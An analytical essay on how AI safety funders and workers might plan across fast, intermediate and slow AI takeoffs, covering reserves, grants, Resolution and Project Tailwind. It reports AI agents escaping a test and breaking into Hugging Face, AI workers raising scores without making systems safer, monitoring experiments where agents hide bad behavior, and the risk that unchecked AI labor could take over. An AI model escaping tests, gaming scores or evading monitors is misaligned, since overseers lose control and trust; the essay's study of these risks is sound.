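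A fast takeoff is the hardest to recognize because it could happen largely inside one company. An outside funder might learn of it from a news leak or a sudden jump in published results, months after it began. In slower takeoffs the signs would be public, though people might still disagree about what they meant.

The time needed to make grants is easier to estimate. Good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision, according to *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), an appeal for donors who can give fast and take risks. That would use up a quarter to half of a twelve-month takeoff before a grantee had hired anyone. The same delay would matter less in a three-year takeoff and hardly at all in an eight-year one.

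People also disagree about whether money will be able to buy useful things in an emergency. Cook and Corlouer expect emergency money to buy less than ordinary money, because people may panic, companies may shut outsiders out for fear of leaks, and researchers who think AGI is near may care less about pay. They also list reasons to expect it to buy more, since everyone would know what kind of AI they were dealing with and a good plan made before the alarm would be ready to carry out.

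A funder can combine the three tests by multiplying their results. The figures below are invented, except the 20% for a fast takeoff, which is Cook and Corlouer's figure for a one-year alarm.

| Takeoff | Chance of recognizing it in time | Share of the reserve it can spend | Good done per dollar, compared with now | Value of a reserved dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 20% | 2 | 0.20 |
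| Intermediate | 80% | 70% | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Slow | 95% | 100% | 1.2 | 1.14 |

With probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, a reserved dollar is worth about 68 cents of ordinary spending today. Some reserve still makes sense, because the first reserved dollars would fund the best emergency projects, while the last dollars of this year's budget fund its weakest projects. But a large reserve makes sense only if we expect money to go much further during takeoff than it does now. If a dollar in an intermediate takeoff did four times as much good as one today, a reserved dollar would be worth about $1.15 on average. The usual reason for expecting money to go further during takeoff is AI labor.

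### Buying AI labor during takeoff

Human researchers are slow to recruit, but a funder could in principle hire thousands of AI workers through an AI company in an afternoon. One 2026 estimate put the money available for AI safety philanthropy at almost $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic shares, though someone whose judgment the estimator respected put it at $40 billion. The field's nonprofits were spending about $1 billion a year. The estimator thought nearly unlimited sums could go only to paying AIs to work on safety during an intelligence explosion or to buying control of distant galaxies afterward, and the galaxies looked like a worse use of money than present grants.

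Funders can't yet be sure that automated safety work would be any good. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, proposes a way to find out. A team would first get about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing. It would have to show that a proxy for safety keeps improving as it spends more, such as the number of distinct, seriously misaligned tendencies that AI agents find in a model. If the team met a target agreed in advance, the funder would add $14 million, then $108 million after a second success, perhaps only a few months later.

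This works best where success is easy to measure. The post's leading example is monitoring, where one set of AI agents can try to hide bad behavior while another tries to catch it, and both improve with more computing power. It works worst for conceptual research, which matters most if current alignment methods turn out to be wrong. The Apollo researcher found current models poor at producing good new ideas, and rewarding them for better ones is hard because graders have to understand the ideas first. AI workers might also learn to raise the score without making anything safer. The post considers that useful to find out, since the funder would then stop before making the larger grants.

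Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that checking everything the AI workers produce would slow the work to human speed, while not checking it would give those workers the power to take over. More money doesn't solve that problem, though research done in advance on how to check the work might. According to the introduction to her interview, no AI company has said what share of its AI labor it would move to safety work when the time comes.

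The speed of takeoff affects who can buy AI labor. In a fast takeoff, the best systems are inside one company, and an outside funder can rent only the previous generation, at whatever price other customers will pay. In an intermediate takeoff, the gap between internal and public systems is a smaller share of the period, and a team with a working method could move from one generation to the next. In a slow takeoff, AI labor would be cheap and widely available, but governments and companies would be buying it too, so a philanthropist's share of the total would be small. The case for holding money in reserve to buy AI labor is therefore strongest for an intermediate takeoff, and it depends on testing the method before takeoff starts.

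### Money now or in two years

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has recently chosen to spend quickly. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking on these risks says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and the growth of the field this year. She argues that money is worth more to organizations today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. She also expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be ready to use their money well. One Coefficient Giving team plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. These claims are about timelines rather than takeoff speed, and she thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes longer.

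*We need unhobbled donors* gives more specific examples of what can't wait. American elections happen on fixed dates, young researchers choose a field once, and a policy group needs years to earn legislators' trust. Its author, who works on communications and policy, is confident that donors should give earlier but less sure how much earlier. The argument is strongest for work with long lead times, which would be too late to start during a fast or intermediate takeoff, and weak for things that anyone could buy later, such as computing time.

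The expected wave of donations also lowers the value of saving. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which might support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. The estimate covers all causes and doesn't subtract shares that owners can't yet sell or choose not to give away. Even a small part of that would far exceed most funders' savings. A donor who saves $50 million for a takeoff in 2030 might then be adding it to billions, instead of spending it now while funding is scarce. A small funder who believes the money will arrive should probably hold no reserve, except for grants that large funders can't make quickly.

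MacAskill has argued for saving money for the intelligence explosion, though he accepts that present opportunities can use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that this figure is far too low, since the 2026 American election alone will absorb about $20 billion and having wise leaders in office when an intelligence explosion begins would be extremely valuable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further, arguing that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible. The disagreement is partly about whether money can change who governs. If it can, donors could usefully spend far more than research groups alone can use, but only until election day.

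### How fast Coefficient Giving is spending

Nobody outside the organization can calculate its spending rate accurately, because it doesn't publish the size of the fortune behind it. Cook and Corlouer reported that it had about $17.8 billion committed to it in 2021, and that Forbes put Moskovitz's wealth at $8.2 billion in October 2022. Spending of $1 billion a year is roughly 6% of the first figure or 12% of the second.

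The fortune also pays for global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, so those percentages understate how fast the AI part is going. If a sixth of the money belonged to AI, as Cook and Corlouer assumed in 2022, $1 billion would be 34% of the AI share using the larger figure for the fortune and 73% using the smaller. Either the organization is spending its AI money at least as fast as the top rate in the table or, as seems more likely, it has decided that AI deserves much more than a sixth. The figures also mix yearly spending with multi-year promises. For example, Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. The old 3% rate no longer describes the biggest funder, but these figures are too imprecise to show whether 10% or 30% would be better.

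### Too few people to give money away

Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. When it advertised for AI grantmakers in May 2026, it estimated that each new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

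One reader doubted this. He said he could name five organizations that could each use an extra $10 million, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that some of those groups want money from other donors for independence, some would use more money in ways that fall below Coefficient's funding bar, and others are waiting for someone to evaluate them. He said much of the work is now finding gaps that need a new organization and persuading someone to found it, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

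So part of the apparent reserve is money that nobody has had time to give away. It is a poor reserve, because grantmakers will still be in short supply during takeoff. If each grantmaker moves $30 million to $100 million a year, paying out $5 billion in six months would take between 100 and 330 of them. Coefficient Giving has shown that it can move faster, approving $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant there now needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Hiring more grantmakers this year would also make next year's reserve more useful.

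### Spending computing power within a takeoff

AI companies face a similar question about scarce computing power once takeoff has begun. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an unreviewed economics paper, models one company whose takeoff lasts 18 months, in the intermediate band. At the start, the company uses 50% of its computing to make AI more capable, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and its total computing doubles every six months. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and lowers the danger from then on. A regulator decides how much computing to take from customers, but may reduce the value of the service they would have received during takeoff by at most 11.5%, or about two months' worth.

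With a constant split, that budget moves the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and the customers' share to 35.2%. Gan finds that the company should do more of the safety work early, with the best ratio of safety computing to customer computing falling by at least 10% a month while both are free to change. Safety knowledge gained early lowers the danger in every remaining month, while a given share of the machines serves customers better later, when there are more machines and better models. Because total computing doubles in six months, safety computing could still grow while its share fell. Customer-funded safety work on this early schedule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower.

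Those probabilities come from Gan's assumptions. He takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut that probability to 40%. He also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. The assumption that matters most for funders is that an hour of safety computing is about as productive late in takeoff as early. The early schedule would be wrong only if that productivity rose more than threefold over the takeoff. People who want to save money for AI labor expect a rise of about that size or larger, since they think later systems will do far better research. The choice between spending early and holding a reserve therefore depends on how much productivity rises, and the staged grants described above are one of the few ways to measure that in advance.

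Gan also tested what happens if the regulator fixes the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases he tested, this made outcomes only slightly worse, as long as safety work did not also make AI more capable. This mildly supports deciding in advance instead of keeping every option open until the crisis.

### Writing a reserve rule

A reserve without a written rule tends to go unspent, because in the first weeks of an apparent takeoff there will always be a good argument for waiting. Cook and Corlouer expect funders to spend little of their money after a real takeoff begins, partly for fear of a false alarm. The rule has to specify what triggers spending, who receives the money and what it is for.

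The trigger should be something outsiders can observe or an auditor inside a company can confirm. A workable first trigger is AI doing more than half of a leading company's research, which is also when Sarma and colleagues would have planners revisit their assumptions. Since no single sign will be certain, the rule can release money in parts. A funder with $100 million in reserve might release $20 million when either the company's own report or an outside evaluation shows that AI has passed the threshold, and the rest when both do. The rule should name the two or three people who decide, give them a week, and release the first part if they can't agree. A false alarm then wastes little money, provided the first $20 million goes to work worth doing anyway.

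The funder should choose recipients and sign agreements with them before the trigger is met. Each recipient should already have a method that can use more money immediately, access to suitable models, and staff who can check the results. If a fast takeoff is a serious possibility, some of the money should already be in the recipients' accounts, with permission to spend it when the trigger is met. The funder should also keep the money it may need first in cash, because AI shares could be hard to sell then.

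The grants can follow the Apollo researcher's stages. The $5 million pilot has to come out of this year's budget, because it takes about a year and a fast takeoff would leave no time to run it later. The $14 million and $108 million grants can stay in the reserve, and the funder can write down now what evidence would release them. If the funder knows what result it wants but not who will achieve it, it can promise to pay whoever does. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if the vaccines met set standards. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them. A promise that took 13 years to achieve this would suit only a slow takeoff, but a smaller one for, say, a reliable way to check AI-written safety research could pay out within months.

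The rule also needs an end date. If no trigger has occurred by 2030, the chance of a fast takeoff in the earlier table falls from 38% to 32%, and some work that was too slow to be worth starting in 2026 becomes worthwhile. The funder could then move a fifth of the reserve into ordinary grants each year, unless its board votes to renew the reserve.

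## Choosing which organizations to fund for which scenario

After deciding how to split money between the scenarios, a funder still has to choose grantees, and organizations differ in which kind of takeoff they could help with. A university group can train people who would matter in an eight-year takeoff, but a six-month takeoff could start and finish between two rounds of student admissions.

### Four tests of fit

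A funder can begin by asking how long an organization's work takes to produce something another person can use. Fast grants don't always lead to fast work. Coefficient Giving approved a mathematics institute in 12 days, and it opened in September 2026, but its first research semester begins in January, according to *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Jackson's interview with the institute's co-founder Jacob Tsimerman. A six-month takeoff that started on the day he founded it would be more than half over by January.

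Access to the leading AI companies matters most when the newest systems are still used only inside those companies. Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, expects companies to keep some of their best models private for long periods and to share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security, and perhaps not even with them.

It is easiest to judge whether a group can change direction within weeks from what it has done before. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent investigation five weeks after the companies disclosed the incident, going by the dates in The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The Review is a student paper, and the article is hostile to the people it describes. Groups with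 classes to teach or contracts to fulfill could hardly have responded that quickly.

The last test is whether the work depends on wide public or government attention. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, used to struggle to get lawmakers to listen. After the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with only one of them, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Work like his can achieve a lot in a visible takeoff but very little in a hidden one.

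The table applies the tests to nine kinds of organization. The ratings are rough judgments about a typical group of each kind, and a particular grantee may differ greatly from it.

| Kind of organization | Time before work pays off | Access to leading companies | Can turn within weeks | Needs wide attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Weeks to months | Full | Yes, if managers agree | No |
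| Independent technical labs | Months to two years | Some | Yes | No |
| Evaluators and forecasters | Weeks to a year | Some, and growing | Yes | Partly |
| Theory groups | Years | Little | Rarely | No |
| University groups | Two to five years | Little | No | No |
| Government institutes | Months, once staffed | Some | Partly | Partly |
| Think tanks | Months to years | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Training programs | One to five years | Little | Partly | No |
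| Public campaigns | Days to years | None | Yes | Completely |

### What each could do in six months

Company safety teams could do the most in a six-month takeoff, because they could test and monitor the system that was improving. They could also ask for more computing power, and the company might not have to slow down to provide it. In Gan's model, taking the extra computing only from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe to within one percentage point of the best plan he tested that also takes some from capability research. The teams' research with no use in the next product takes years, and their employer can stop it at any time. An October 2026 item in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just fired three staff who were working to keep its models monitorable. Philanthropists don't need to pay company teams, but they can pay other groups to develop methods the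 teams could adopt.

In a fast takeoff, independent technical labs could experiment on public models, hand finished methods to the companies and lend people to an emergency investigation, as Redwood did. They could not grow, because a researcher who joined in the second month would hardly be useful by the sixth. FAR.AI is using funding committed in 2025 to expand its research and field-building (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Such growth takes a couple of years to produce results.

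Evaluators might be the first outsiders to learn that a fast takeoff had begun. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The September 2026 accord also asks companies to let outsiders assess their safety practices. But these promises are voluntary, and the Center thinks the accord adds little to what the companies had already offered. An investigation as long as the one into the Hugging Face incident would take a fifth of a six-month takeoff, so evaluators should agree on a few quick checks with the companies in advance. Evaluators also need years to design tests hard enough for later systems. Forecasters do most of their useful work before a fast takeoff starts, although in a slow one they could correct their forecasts every year.

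Theory groups look for mathematical reasons to trust an AI system. In six months they could tell a company whether its safety argument is flawed, but probably not supply a better one. Most of their work needs years because nobody knows how to reach the results they want. AI help might shorten that, and Resolution cites recent progress by leading models on research mathematics.

Universities fit a slow takeoff best, because they need years to train researchers and to produce results that people outside the AI companies will believe. Professors and students could leave their projects and join other groups for half a year, but a university could not reorganize itself around a takeoff in that time.

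A government institute could test the models it already had access to and brief ministers the same week, but it would need years to obtain new legal powers or hire a large staff. Some institutes also fund slower work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a grant program called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the program had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. Keeping good people is another long-term problem. For example, Resolution's founders include UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team.

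Think tanks could give officials proposals written in advance. The lawmakers at Soares's meeting were asking "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?", and a group with a two-page answer ready would be very useful that week. But passing a law takes much longer. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin thought in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to advance, but that it would be hard to find the 67 needed to override a presidential veto.

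Training programs could do almost nothing new in six months, because even if a course started in the first month, nobody would have time to supervise its graduates. They could still help with staffing by keeping a list of alumni willing to change jobs at short notice. Their ordinary work takes years to produce results, since graduates need time to become senior enough to lead.

Public campaigns could reach their existing audiences within a day. One example is Team Human, which more than 60 online creators launched in October 2026 to demand an international slowdown. It would still need a visible event to talk about, and it couldn't create one if the takeoff were hidden inside a company. Public interest in AI also starts low. The pollster David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz, found that AI's importance to American voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but it still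 ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Campaigns need years to turn that kind of interest into lasting membership.

### Comparative advantage

The ratings don't determine which group should do what, because a strong group may be better than a weak one at everything. For example, suppose that in a year group A, perhaps an experienced evaluator, can produce 8 units of fast-takeoff work or 4 units of slow-takeoff work, and group B, perhaps a university group, can produce 3 units of either. A is better at both, so a funder might be tempted to ask it to cover both scenarios.

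However, A gives up 2 units of fast-takeoff work for each unit of slow-takeoff work it does, while B gives up only 1. B therefore has the comparative advantage in slow-takeoff work, even though A does more of it in a year.

| Who does what | Fast-takeoff work | Slow-takeoff work |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups split their time evenly | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| B does only slow, A spends 7/8 of its time on fast | 7 | 3.5 |
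| B does only slow, A does only fast | 8 | 3 |
| Both do only fast | 11 | 0 |

When both groups split their time evenly, A produces 4 units of fast-takeoff work and 2 of slow-takeoff work, and B produces 1.5 of each, for a total of 5.5 fast and 3.5 slow. If B does only slow work, it produces 3 units, and A can produce the remaining 0.5 with an eighth of its time (4 ÷ 8 = 0.5). A can then spend the other seven eighths on fast work and produce 7 units, so the funder gets 1.5 more units of fast work for the same money.

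The best row depends on how much the funder values slow work relative to fast work. If a unit of slow work is worth less than 1 unit of fast work, both groups should work on fast takeoff. If it is worth between 1 and 2 units, both groups should specialize completely, and if it is worth more than 2, both should work on slow takeoff. The earlier example, where other funders had already put $30 million into slow takeoff, would fall in the first case, because another dollar there was worth about a third as much as a dollar spent on fast takeoff.

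Funders can easily get the ratios wrong. Suppose B could produce 3 units of fast work but only 1 of slow. B would then give up 3 units of fast work for each unit of slow work, which is more than A would give up, so A should do the slow work instead of B. The two groups could then produce 3.5 units of slow work and 4 of fast, compared with 3.5 and 3 if B were assigned to slow work. Before assigning roles, a funder should ask each group what it would have to stop doing, because group leaders know this better than they know how their output compares with other people's.

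### How Coefficient Giving divides the work

Coefficient Giving specializes by team within one organization. In its global catastrophic risks (GCR) division, the teams for AI policy, technical AI safety, biosecurity, and training and recruiting people each cover a theme regardless of timeline. The newest team, Short Timelines Special Projects, plans for transformative AI arriving soon, which it considers plausible within one to four years.

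According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, the team's task is to find projects that would matter especially in that scenario and that no other team covers. The team sometimes makes a grant, but more often it writes a plan for an organization that doesn't exist, finds someone to start it, or brings together people who should be talking. The division's leaders decide how high to set the bar for grants across all the teams and which teams get scarce staff time.

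A separate team for short timelines can take on strange projects that matter only if AI arrives in 2028, which a policy team with hundreds of good applications would seldom get around to. In the ad, Coefficient Giving gives three reasons to have such a team even without being sure that timelines are short: the evidence has shifted toward short timelines, the harm from being unprepared would probably far exceed the expense of preparing, and much of the work is useful on any timeline. The last claim is hard to check from outside, and the ad's purpose is to recruit people.

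The team's scope is set by date, though, not by takeoff speed. In the earlier table of dates and speeds, only 17 of the 38 percentage points for a fast takeoff are for one that begins by the end of 2029. More than half of the probability of a fast takeoff is therefore outside the team's main period, and the other teams have to prepare for that case alongside their other planning. Coefficient Giving partly addresses this by having the team study the takeoff itself. The ad is for researchers who would study how nonprofits could secure computing power during an intelligence explosion and which physical technologies might suddenly become decisive.

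In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* listed an example task for a new chief of staff, which was to write a memo on how much of the division's work was a bet on short timelines and how the division could move in either direction. That suggests the leaders did not yet have this figure. Any funder with more than a few grants could use a similar memo that separately covers takeoff speed.

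The other teams create grantees too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving's staff think dozens of new projects are needed, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialized outside auditors. EA Funds, which is launching a fund for transformative AI, defends open applications because it expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Creating grantees suits a funder who knows which scenario it has too few projects for, and open applications help it check its understanding of the scenarios.

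### Resolution as a bet

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is to Resolution, a nonprofit. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution began in June 2026 and the grant was announced in July. Resolution's founders come from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They want to find principled reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. They plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, any or all of which could fail, and to have AI systems do much of the work.

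The plan assumes short timelines, since the founders write about the next two or three years. They write less about takeoff speed, but the plan fits an intermediate takeoff best. It requires AI systems that can do theoretical research while people can still check their work, and companies then have to adopt the results before superintelligence arrives. The founders say they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

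They also argue that a faster takeoff strengthens the case for putting the research in one organization. Separate groups that share ideas every six months would get six rounds of sharing before superintelligence in a three-year takeoff, but only one in a six-month takeoff. Researchers in the same building can share ideas every week.

Resolution is less suited to a fast takeoff. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, two years after launch, so it would be only half built if takeoff began next year. Its founders could have solved the problems of access and security by joining an AI company. They chose independence partly because they might need to warn the public, and partly because they think company research has narrowed to too few ideas. Independence is the biggest disadvantage in a fast takeoff, when access matters most. Still, the founders count proof that alignment is hard as a useful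 result, and a warning published before takeoff would be useful however fast the takeoff was.

Another weakness of Resolution is that it would train far too few researchers for a slow takeoff. It wants experienced researchers and doesn't plan to train people who need much mentoring, and it concedes that its hiring may take senior people from new groups elsewhere.

The grant has a fixed part of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Making about a third of the money conditional protects the funder if the organization fails to grow, but not if the funder has planned for the wrong scenario, because neither condition refers to AI progress. A funder could add a condition that does, for example by releasing extra computing money early when the trigger used in a reserve rule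 is met.

### Project Tailwind as a bet

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found new AI safety organizations. It argues for this by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. Aviation has accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has auditors, but people have only recently begun to build anything similar for AI. The project pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Its list of ideas, *Build something important*, is also open to existing teams.

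Coefficient Giving offers founders $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build the organization over 18 to 36 months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Larger grants can follow. A founder who started in January 2027 and used both periods in full would finish between April 2029 and July 2031. The earlier table gives a 35% chance that takeoff starts by the end of 2029, so some of these organizations could still be growing when it starts. Founders can shorten this timeline by applying for the second grant after three months if the idea is working.

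Tailwind is thus mainly a bet that takeoff is at least two or three years away, and it depends less on how fast takeoff will be. An accident investigator that already has staff and agreements with companies would be useful in a fast or slow takeoff. If takeoff started next year, the money would have done more good in existing groups, which don't have to set up an office and payroll first. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that some projects belong inside an existing organization, especially if they need established relationships or access to something scarce. Access to AI companies is probably the best example, so a project that needs it and has to be ready by 2028 should usually start as a new team in an existing group.

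### When every grantee moves to the same scenario

Funders can choose groups that plan for different scenarios and still end up with all of them preparing for the same one, because the groups change course afterwards. In November 2026 METR reported on how quickly AI research was accelerating, and many people shortened their timelines at once. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's main scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez told listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast that she would no longer hedge when people asked whether to switch to AI safety. Resolution's founders worry that urgent work will pull in their own staff too.

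Each group's decision may be sensible on its own. But if groups A and B both switch to fast takeoff, the funder gets 11 units of fast work and no slow work, instead of 8 and 3. The funder may also be unable to reverse the change, because a university group that stops admitting students for an emergency project has a gap in its training for years afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks people have updated too much. He advises preparing both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that still looks mostly normal.

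Evidence that takeoff is more likely to be fast, and not just early, can justify moving some groups to fast-takeoff work. The best groups to move are those that can change their work within weeks and have access to AI companies. A theory group or training program would gain little by switching, since it would be poor at the new work.

The opposite mistake is to ask every grantee to hedge. That leads to the outcome in the first row of the comparative-advantage table, where both groups split their time and get less done. It is better for each grantee to specialize and for the funder to balance the scenarios across its grants. The funder can record which scenario each grant is for, add up the totals once a year, and ask grantees to tell it before they move more than, say, a quarter of their staff to a different scenario. It can then fill any gap with new money and leave the staffing decision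 to the grantee.

### Long-run work judged on short-run output

Coefficient Giving warns Tailwind's founders that they will have little feedback and may spend years on an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure". These conditions are hardest on groups preparing for a slow takeoff. A theory group with a five-year plan and grants of 9 to 18 months has to reapply for money three to six times before it finishes, so it learns to choose problems that produce a paper before the next application.

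Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argues in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that constantly having to justify one's work to funders distracts people at best, and usually distorts what they do, as it has in academic science. He recommends unconditional grants to people with a good record, and says he has benefited from such a grant, which pays for his blog. He adds that the projects big funders find easy to understand are probably already getting money, so a donor who personally knows a less obvious group has more room to help.

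Unconditional money makes failure harder to notice, and a funder with many grantees can't know all of them well. A middle course is to fund long-run work for three to five years and agree at the start what progress would look like after each year. For a theory group, progress could include proving that a promising approach can't work. Resolution argues that theory has an advantage here, because people can check a proof in a way that they can't check a rising score. An outside specialist should review progress, since a generalist grantmaker will tend to count papers.

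The same mismatch can hurt groups that prepare for a fast takeoff. If a funder judges an emergency team by its publications, the team will publish instead of testing its procedures for the first week of a takeoff. It would be better for the funder to run a rehearsal, for example by giving the team an invented incident on Monday morning and reviewing what it has produced by Friday.

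## Deciding whether to specialize or hedge in a career

A funder can spread money across takeoff scenarios, but a person who splits a career across them may never get very good at anything. A community can still prepare for several scenarios if its members specialize in different ones.

### Two people and two takeoffs

Suppose a takeoff is either fast or slow. A specialist produces 10 units of useful work if the takeoff is the kind they trained for and 3 if it is not, while a generalist produces 6 in either case. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can do better together than either could alone.

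| Pair | Fast takeoff | Longer takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist in each | 13 | 13 |
| Two generalists | 12 | 12 |
| Two fast-takeoff specialists | 20 | 6 |
| Two longer-takeoff specialists | 6 | 20 |

Two people who specialize in opposite scenarios produce more in total than two generalists, 13 units to 12, whichever takeoff happens. Their advantage depends on how much the specialist whose scenario doesn't happen can still produce. If that person produced 2 units instead of 3, the two pairs would tie, and below 2 the generalists would produce more.

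The break-even output for mismatched specialists rises as people treat more scenarios as separate specialties. With three scenarios, a team with one specialist in each produces 10 + 3 + 3 = 16 units, while three generalists produce 18. The two mismatched specialists would have to produce 4 units each for the teams to tie. People should therefore treat two speeds as different specialties only if the work requires really different skills.

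People who choose a specialty on their own will tend to pick the same one. With a 38% chance of a fast takeoff and 62% of a longer one, a longer-takeoff specialist expects to produce 7.3 units of work, a generalist 6 and a fast-takeoff specialist 5.7. If 100 people all specialize in longer takeoffs for this reason, they produce 1,000 units in a longer takeoff but only 300 in a fast one, half of what generalists would produce. Under logarithmic returns, this is worth as much as a guaranteed 633 units, while an even split between the two specialties is worth 650. The best split is about 72 longer-takeoff specialists and 28 fast-takeoff specialists, with more of the latter if work has more leverage in a fast takeoff.

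The nonprofit 80,000 Hours calls this way of deciding "single-player" thinking, because each person assumes that nobody else will react. Its *Doing good together* recommends working out the best allocation of people across open jobs and then moving the community toward it. The organization's own influence makes this harder, since many readers take the same advice. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI, it acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

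### When one person should hedge

The example gives the mismatched specialist a fixed 3 units, but the real number depends mostly on how long retraining takes. Someone who prepared for a fast takeoff could retrain for two years of an eight-year takeoff and still work for six. If the takeoff lasts nine months, someone who prepared for a longer one would have to notice, retrain and find a job within about seven months just to reach the break-even of 2. People whose skills suit longer takeoffs therefore have more reason to hedge. They could do it with little time, for example by agreeing in advance to join an emergency team and rehearsing with it once a year.

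Retraining can't replace some kinds of experience. A fast-takeoff specialist can learn to draft regulations in a year, but can't acquire ten years of seniority in a ministry.

Technical researchers have another reason to hedge, because takeoff begins when AI can do their job. In a long takeoff, a researcher who can only run experiments might become much less useful early on. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd says he expects skills such as social skills, messy judgment calls and checking AI output to become more valuable. He gives the example of radiologists, whose employment has risen even though AI reads images well, because they spend only about a third of their time on images.

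Operations and communications skills also transfer well between scenarios. Organizations that 80,000 Hours surveyed often said their biggest shortage was in operations, such as hiring, accounting and management. If a good operations manager produces 8 units at any takeoff speed, two managers produce 16. A fast-takeoff specialist and a slow-takeoff specialist, each producing 10 units in their own scenario, would match that only if each could produce 6 in the other scenario, which few could manage.

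It doesn't matter to the AI safety community which of its members specialized in the wrong takeoff scenario, but those members may be out of work. The freelancer in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) rebuilt a website that gathers signatures and took a short course on AI safety, while continuing commercial projects to earn a living. That is a sensible hedge for someone without savings, though it slows the move into AI safety. A funder who wants more people to specialize could cover a few months' living expenses for those whose scenario does not happen.

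Specializing also works badly when people don't know what others are doing. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of a group that needs one researcher and one outreach worker. Carlie would produce 2 units in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. The best plan puts Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, for a total of 8. But if Dave goes into outreach regardless, Carlie would add nothing there and should do research. Her best choice therefore depends on what Dave does, which she might not know.

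80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how good their next-best candidate is, and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. It also helps to ask how large a yearly donation the organization would accept instead of hiring the applicant. 80,000 Hours considers its findings uncertain and suspects these comparisons matter less in a large field, where adding one person hardly changes the value of the next. Applicants who can't get answers have a good reason to learn skills that are useful in several takeoff scenarios.

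### How soon each path pays off

| Path | Time to first useful work | Where it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Joining an AI company's safety team, a technical lab or a government institute now | Weeks to months | Any speed, and the best choice for an early, fast takeoff |
| Grantmaking | Months | Takeoffs at least a year or two away, or long enough for grantees to hire |
| Doctorate | Some research within two years, full value after three to seven | Slow takeoffs, and takeoffs of any speed that start after about 2031 |
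| Government career from a junior post | Five to ten years for real influence | Slow takeoffs, and late ones of any speed if the official can act in an emergency |
| Outreach to students | Five years or more | Late takeoffs, and slow ones |

The times are rough judgments. Jobs that have an immediate impact are also not open to everyone. A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that its generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, and that four such hires moved a great deal of money within 18 months. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The grantmaker said that the organization can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers.

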